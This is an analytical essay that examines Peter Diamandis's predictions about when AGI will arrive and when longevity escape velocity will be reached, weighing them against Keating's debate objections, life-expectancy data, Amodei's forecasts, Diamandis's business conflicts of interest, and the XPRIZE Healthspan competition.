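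### What company leaders know

Diamandis also relies on what the heads of AI companies tell him. Unlike outsiders, they see models before release, know how much computing power they have ordered, and can watch how much of their research AI is doing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw some of this evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public still has to take much on trust.

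Luu's survey gives some reason to trust insiders. He found that Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft had been remarkably good at seeing which technologies would matter, which he attributes to their deep knowledge and the information flowing into the company. But their timeframes were too vague to score, and Diamandis needs the people he quotes to be right about timing as well.

Predictions that AGI will arrive soon also help these companies. A firm spending billions on data centres needs investors who believe the pay-off is near, and the same belief attracts researchers and customers. Companies also have some reason to avoid early dates, because predicting AGI within two years invites regulation. Hinton, who had left Google by the time Diamandis relayed his estimate, gave ten to twenty years. His estimate alone proves little, but Diamandis's sample leans towards people with a commercial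 interest in AI.

The most interesting testimony comes from Hassabis, who once thought AGI would take five more breakthroughs and now sees an even chance that it needs none, according to what Diamandis told Keating on Into the Impossible. Hassabis is well placed to judge, but his estimate leaves an even chance that AGI does need another breakthrough, and nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

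### Keating's objections

Keating's debate with Diamandis came out on 1 June 2026 (Into the Impossible). In his introduction, Keating said that when Diamandis had been wrong about the timeline, he had expected things to take longer than they did. But the forecasts Diamandis had relayed for 2024 and 2025 gave dates that were too early.

Keating's main objection was about insight. Einstein realised that a man in a falling lift would feel no gravity, and Keating thinks this idea depended on having a body and knowing what falling feels like. In a test he had run with a student, Evan Watson, language models failed to get from the data on Mercury's orbit to Einstein's explanation that curved space-time causes the orbit's previously unexplained drift.

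It is hard to know how much this shows. The episode's description says the models had trained only on physics from before 1911, but in the conversation Keating said he would like to see such a model, and worried that existing ones had already learned about relativity from films and everything else. A model trained on nothing later than 1911 would also have far less text to learn from than a modern one, and might fail for that reason alone. Einstein needed eight years to get from the falling man to the finished theory, and a friend helped him with the mathematics.

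Keating also worried that language models running on graphics chips might be a "local maximum", a design so successful that everyone keeps improving it and nobody looks for a better one. He compared it to the QWERTY keyboard. Diamandis agreed that this was a real question and wondered whether language models might help discover their own successor. That is possible, but it doesn't establish a date.

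Diamandis conceded, perhaps unintentionally, that scale may not be enough. Keating asked if the 50,000 physics students he attributed to India's institutes of technology would produce more Nobel-level breakthroughs simply because of their number. Diamandis replied that intelligence was "required, but insufficient", and that one had to multiply it by mindset, meaning curiosity, purpose and a habit of reasoning from first principles. If that also holds for machines, doubling their computing power won't be enough by itself to produce such breakthroughs.

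His argument was stronger on mathematics, although he said it was "not my particular field". Keating cited the mathematician Terence Tao, who had told him that models were very good at checking proofs but couldn't reproduce Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Diamandis answered with Wissner-Gross's view that "math is cooked". He said that models were already far ahead of most people with doctorates in the subject, though perhaps not yet ahead of the very best, and that nobody had predicted how much they could do.

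Within six months, events had supported Diamandis's view. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a deterministic linear-time method for finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. Models can now do much more than check proofs. Keating's point about Einstein still partly holds, because the three researchers started with a question that others had already stated exactly, while Einstein had to work out what to ask.

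Diamandis admitted that his five-year deadline for solving the sciences was "not provable", which is to his credit, since no forecast can be proved in advance. But he gave no probability and, unlike Keating, didn't say what would change his mind. Later, when Keating asked whether Silicon Valley was creating a secular theology, Diamandis answered "Of course we are" and said that the Singularity was in one sense a religion.

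Keating also asked whether lawyers and regulation would hold everything up. Diamandis said he avoids them as much as he can. He expects AI to untangle conflicting laws and appears to have said it will do so "when we give it permission". Getting that permission could be the slow part, and faster computers wouldn't necessarily speed it up.

### Becker and the charts

Earlier in the conversation, Keating had raised *More Everything Forever*, a book by Adam Becker, a physicist turned journalist. In Keating's paraphrase, Becker argues that technology billionaires are trying to build the future they imagined as nine-year-old *Star Trek* fans, and that their utopia will inevitably become a dystopia. "Oh, my God, what a loser," Diamandis replied. He pointed to the charts of human progress in *We Are as Gods* and asked where that progress had come from if not technology, and whether politicians had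 got better.

Vaccines and clean water saved children partly because governments paid for vaccination campaigns and sewers, and literacy rose largely because states built schools and made children attend them. The charts are good evidence against the view that technology has made life worse, but they don't address Becker's worry, as Keating described it, about what a few very rich people will do with the next technology. They also can't support a date for AGI, because child mortality would have fallen just as far by now whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2060.

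## The longevity claims tied to the AI dates

Diamandis tells his audience that AI will help them live long enough to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of life expectancy for each year that passes. He estimates that medicine now adds a quarter to a third of a year annually, so progress would have to be three to four times as fast.

### What escape velocity requires

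The biological theorist Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, calculated the threshold from death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within a year rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10% a year, a woman of 71 would face about the same risk as she had at 70. With faster cuts, her remaining life expectancy would grow as she aged. By the same arithmetic, a cut of 2% a year would gain her only about a fifth of a year, or 73 days.

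Each treatment would only have to keep patients alive until a better one was available. De Grey reckoned that a 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients another 20 years, long enough for researchers to develop the next treatment. If death rates kept falling by 10% a year, he thought, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

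Diamandis made the same argument in New York in May 2025, when he told a crowd that twenty extra healthy years would be "the bridge to the next twenty years". De Grey was more cautious about timing. In 2004 he expected no effective rejuvenation therapies for at least 25 years, and said they could take 100. That made 2029 the earliest likely date for the first therapies, not for escape velocity.

### How fast life expectancy is rising

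Diamandis's estimate was once about right. For 160 years, female life expectancy in whichever country held the record rose by about three months a year. But *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) found a marked slowdown in a comparison of 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019.

| Population | Yearly gain in life expectancy | Speed-up needed to gain a year per year |
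|---|---|---|
| Diamandis's estimate | 91 to 122 days | 3 to 4 times |
| Men, 1992 to mid-2000s | about 100 days | 3.7 times |
| Women, 1992 to mid-2000s | about 72 days | 5 times |
| Men, 2018–19 | 55 days | 6.6 times |
| Women, 2018–19 | 35 days | 10 times |
| Men in the longest-lived region, 2010s | 96 days | 3.8 times |
| Women in the longest-lived region, 2010s | 48 days | 7.6 times |

The slowdown doesn't prove that people are near a biological limit. Men's life expectancy in the longest-lived region rose faster in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Bonnet and colleagues link the slower gains elsewhere to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in much of Germany and France. Other regions could presumably catch up, but even the leaders are far from escape velocity.

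S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist, thinks life expectancy is near a limit. His 2024 paper in *Nature Aging* found that life expectancy in the world's longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. He argues that medicine has already prevented most early deaths, so each new advance against disease adds less to life expectancy. But he calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and thinks treatments for ageing itself could break through it.

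Diamandis and Olshansky therefore agree that curing one disease after another won't be enough. They disagree about how soon anyone will be able to slow ageing. Past life expectancy data can't settle that, because nobody in the data had taken a drug that slowed ageing.

### The dates for escape velocity

In April 2024 Diamandis cited Kurzweil's date of 2029 for longevity escape velocity. On 30 March 2025, TechSpot reported, he tweeted that it was so close that his followers' "sole responsibility right now" was to avoid "dying from something stupid". In April 2025 he expected it "sometime in the next decade", which could mean by 2035 or at any time in the 2030s. Another interviewer gave Kurzweil's forecast as 2029 to 2033 and said that Diamandis believed the world was on track.

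He has also given a date for escape velocity as his own belief, which he has rarely done for AGI. In The Buzz Business' undated *The future of healthspan*, he says that it "could become a reality by 2030" for people in good health with access to new technologies. Life expectancy is an average over a whole population, so a few thousand clients of expensive clinics could live much longer without noticeably raising it.

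Diamandis was more patient when Friend interviewed him for the New Yorker. Dave Blundin had told Friend that Diamandis, then 64, might live forever or might "miss by a year". Diamandis looked stricken on hearing this. He conceded that much of the early research had not worked out and that "we don't really understand the biology of aging yet". Then he said he would consider it a failure unless everyone got twenty to thirty more healthy years within the next twenty-five years.

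That is an average of 0.8 to 1.2 healthy years gained per calendar year up to 2050. The minimum he would accept is therefore slightly below escape velocity, two decades after the date he gave The Buzz Business. The goal is still very ambitious, particularly because he said "everyone".

### From AGI to a longer life

For AI to extend lives in this way, it must become better than human scientists, work out why people age and design treatments. The treatments must then pass trials, and doctors must give them to patients. Diamandis argues in his newsletter that the intelligence applied to ageing is "compounding with every experiment, every dataset, every clinical milestone". But more intelligence would speed up some of these steps much more than others.

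Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the most careful case for a large speed-up in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Scientists could have made many of these discoveries sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that AI working as a "virtual biologist", planning experiments and directing laboratory robots, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

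Laboratory work would speed up less, because cells still take time to grow and mice to age, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished. Amodei therefore thinks AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, but is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years in one.

Clinical trials are even harder to speed up. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since researchers need large studies to detect a small benefit. He thinks a drug with a large effect could go from start to finish in about a year. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, but those trials only had to count infections over a few months, whereas ageing takes decades. To test a drug against ageing quickly, researchers need a biological measure that predicts how long people will live, and that stays reliable once developers design drugs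 to improve it. Amodei guesses that this measure may be the most important thing missing. AI might help to find it, but researchers would still have to check its predictions against how long people actually live.

In his newsletter on his March 2026 summit, which a blogger reposted as *The Longevity Singularity* (2026), Diamandis writes that AI "collapses 10 years → 18 months" in drug discovery. The steps he describes are generating hypotheses, testing them in simulation and taking the successful ones to the laboratory, which do not include human trials.

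The same newsletter gives inconsistent dates for the treatment it promotes most, epigenetic reprogramming, which resets the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. It puts the first approved therapies two to five years away, but later says that therapies will *enter* trials in two to five years. Approval could easily come several years after trials begin, and by the newsletter's own figures 90% of drug candidates fail. Friend reports that resetting cells has made mice live 30% longer, but that taking it too far produces tumours filled with teeth and hair.

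### What Amodei said and how Diamandis used it

Amodei's essay includes the forecast that Diamandis likes best, a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. Amodei repeated it at Davos in January 2025, calling it a guess and "not a very exact science", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade*. He said it was "not at all crazy" to think that people might double the lifespan in a hundred years of biology, and that AI might deliver that century of progress in five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right".

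Friend says that Diamandis immediately began citing this as confirmation that longer lives were close, although Amodei was an expert in AI and not in medicine. That criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei used to work in biology and neuroscience. The bigger problem is that Amodei's five to ten years start only when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and running as millions of copies. He says only that a lifespan of 150 might make escape velocity possible, with "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

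His evidence for the doubling is also thin. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". But he acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Saving a small child can add seventy years to a life, but medicine can't add that many years to the life of a person who is already seventy.

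Amodei also cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. De Grey argued in 2004 that eating less, or taking drugs that mimic the effects, would extend life by a smaller proportion in long-lived species, perhaps by about the same number of months or years as in short-lived ones. If that holds for the drugs he cites, the gain in people would be tiny.

Amodei's forecast, even if correct, also conflicts with Diamandis's 2030 date for escape velocity. If powerful AI arrives in 2029, the five to ten years of rapid progress that Amodei predicts would end between 2034 and 2039. Reaching escape velocity by 2030 would leave one year to make the discoveries, run the trials and treat patients. It would therefore have to come from medicines already in development, not from AGI in 2029. A date of "sometime in the next decade" fits the AI argument much better.

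### The biologists' objections

Diamandis often says that people think linearly in an exponential world. Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, replied to Friend that the biological problems "also get exponentially harder as you go deeper". If both men are right, the gains in lifespan depend on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. If capacity doubles every year and each extra year of life takes twice as much work as the last, medicine would add one year of life per year, just enough to keep pace with ageing. If each extra year takes four times as much work as the last, medicine would add only half a year of life per year.

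Nobody knows the real figures, but optimistic predictions in biology have been wrong before. In the 1990s, after scientists doubled a worm's lifespan by changing one gene, the biologist Gordon Lithgow predicted that mammals' lifespans would double within five years. His colleague Simon Melov predicted an even larger increase. Melov now says that the horizon for huge breakthroughs "has never gotten any closer".

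Verdin also raised the *Nature Aging* paper at a meeting of longevity clinics where Diamandis spoke, and said he worried about the field's credibility. Diamandis told the meeting that mindset was very important and that optimists live 15% longer than pessimists. Even if optimism does lengthen life, that doesn't answer Verdin's question of whether the therapies would work.

Charles Brenner, who studies metabolism at the City of Hope research centre, spoke straight after Diamandis at another conference. He told Worth that Diamandis had said there was no limit to human lifespan, and that in his own talk he had tried to give the audience a more realistic view by tracing such claims back to Herodotus. The long history of false claims is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't prove that the latest claim is false.

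### Who would get the treatments

Critics also say Diamandis overlooks inequality. In the United States, the poorer half of households hold less than 4% of the wealth, and Friend notes that the richest Americans already live a dozen years longer than the poorest. Fountain Life charges $21,500 a year, plus about $5,000 for supplements and extra tests.

Diamandis put the question to researchers at his 2026 summit, and *The Longevity Singularity* gives their answer as "a couple hundred bucks a month". The newsletter's reasons are that patients would need gene therapy only once or occasionally, manufacturing costs would fall, everyone on Earth is a potential customer, and governments and insurers would contribute because healthy people cost them less.

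These are sensible reasons to expect falling prices, but $200 a month for eight billion people would still come to about $19 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. In the poorest countries, $200 a month is more than the average income. Governments might well pay if the treatment kept people out of hospital, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

Friend also asked what would happen if an immortal Jeff Bezos amassed seventy trillion dollars or Vladimir Putin stayed in power for a century. Diamandis suggested looking at the benefits and imagined well-meaning wealthy leaders funding science as Queen Isabella had funded Columbus. He admitted that human selfishness sometimes troubled him in the middle of the night, but he hoped people would behave better once nothing was scarce.

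### His stakes in the companies he promotes

Diamandis stands to profit if people believe that longer lives are coming soon. He has a stake in the field through Fountain Life and through Bold Capital, a venture firm with $600 million under investment, about 60% of it in companies that aim to extend healthy life. Customers can pay $70,000 to join a "Platinum Trip" to meet longevity scientists, invest in their experimental therapies and obtain them for personal use. His membership programme, Abundance360, advertises a briefing with him that offers "direct entry to pre-market opportunities".

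These roles overlap in Diamandis's dealings with Immunis, which makes an injection of molecules that embryonic stem cells secrete. In one trial, elderly people with arthritic knees gained 6% in leg muscle. Diamandis's fund invested in the company, he showcased it on a Platinum Trip, and he put its head on a panel he was moderating. Fountain Life was about to try the injection on two hundred patients, including Diamandis. He told Friend that he was "a walking conflict of interest" but that he announced his conflicts.

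Disclosure helps, but it doesn't make the treatments safe. Diamandis had praised ExThera Medical's blood filter, saying it could remove metastatic cancer. In January 2025 the New York Times reported that ExThera had sold thousands of its devices to a company with a clinic in Antigua, and that at least six patients had died after treatment there. ExThera maintains that patients knew the treatment was experimental. Diamandis told Friend that the report had "paused a lot of Fountain Life's plans" with ExThera, then added that ExThera had also had "some incredible breakthroughs".

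### XPRIZE Healthspan

XPRIZE Healthspan, a competition Diamandis's foundation launched in 2023, is the part of his longevity programme with a proper test. De Grey had suggested a longevity prize in 2007, but more than fifty billionaires declined to fund one, and there was no obvious way to compare therapies without waiting for the participants to die. XPRIZE Healthspan avoids that wait by measuring how well people function.

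According to XPRIZE's *20 Healthspan Finalist Teams Advance in the Race to Extend Healthy Aging*, a winning therapy must restore muscle, brain and immune function by at least ten years, and ideally twenty, in people aged 50 to 90 after no more than a year of treatment. Jamie Justice, the scientist who runs the competition, told Friend that a ten-year improvement in one of the three had seemed possible to her, but that improving all three felt "crazy". Diamandis looked at her data, decided that ten years was very doable and proposed twenty.

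As of 2025, the planned tests covered aerobic fitness, leg power, memory and processing speed, and a blood test would probably measure immunity. Diamandis had considered a "clock" that estimates biological age from chemical marks on DNA, but he and his colleagues decided that what people could do was a better guide.

On 11 August 2026 the judges named 20 finalists and gave ten of them $1 million each. Park (2026) explains in *Which Anti-Aging Ideas Actually Work?* that all entrants had to use the same measures and show early promise in people. One of the ten, the Japanese company Time Traveler, makes a supplement from tiny particles released by parsley cells. Old mice that drank it could hang from a wire cage for longer, and it lowered inflammation in a group of 40 people. These results are promising, but they fall far short of making three systems of the body work as they did ten years earlier.

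Diamandis has no say in the judging. "We had to legally remove Peter," Justice told Friend, because the entrants included Immunis, a company run by his best friend, and several clinics that compete with Fountain Life. Immunis was not among the ten winners in August. The finalists will run trials until 2029, the University of Utah will handle the data, and XPRIZE will award up to $81 million in 2030.

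Even a winning entry might not extend life. De Grey was delighted with the competition but told Friend that its tests probably don't cover all the ways the body ages, and that a person who delayed 90% of them would still die "probably right on schedule". Justice avoids the question of escape velocity, according to the notes on the podcast Health Longevity Secrets, but thinks the first person to reach 150 is probably alive today. She told Friend she would not have taken the job if the prize had rewarded longer life instead of better health.
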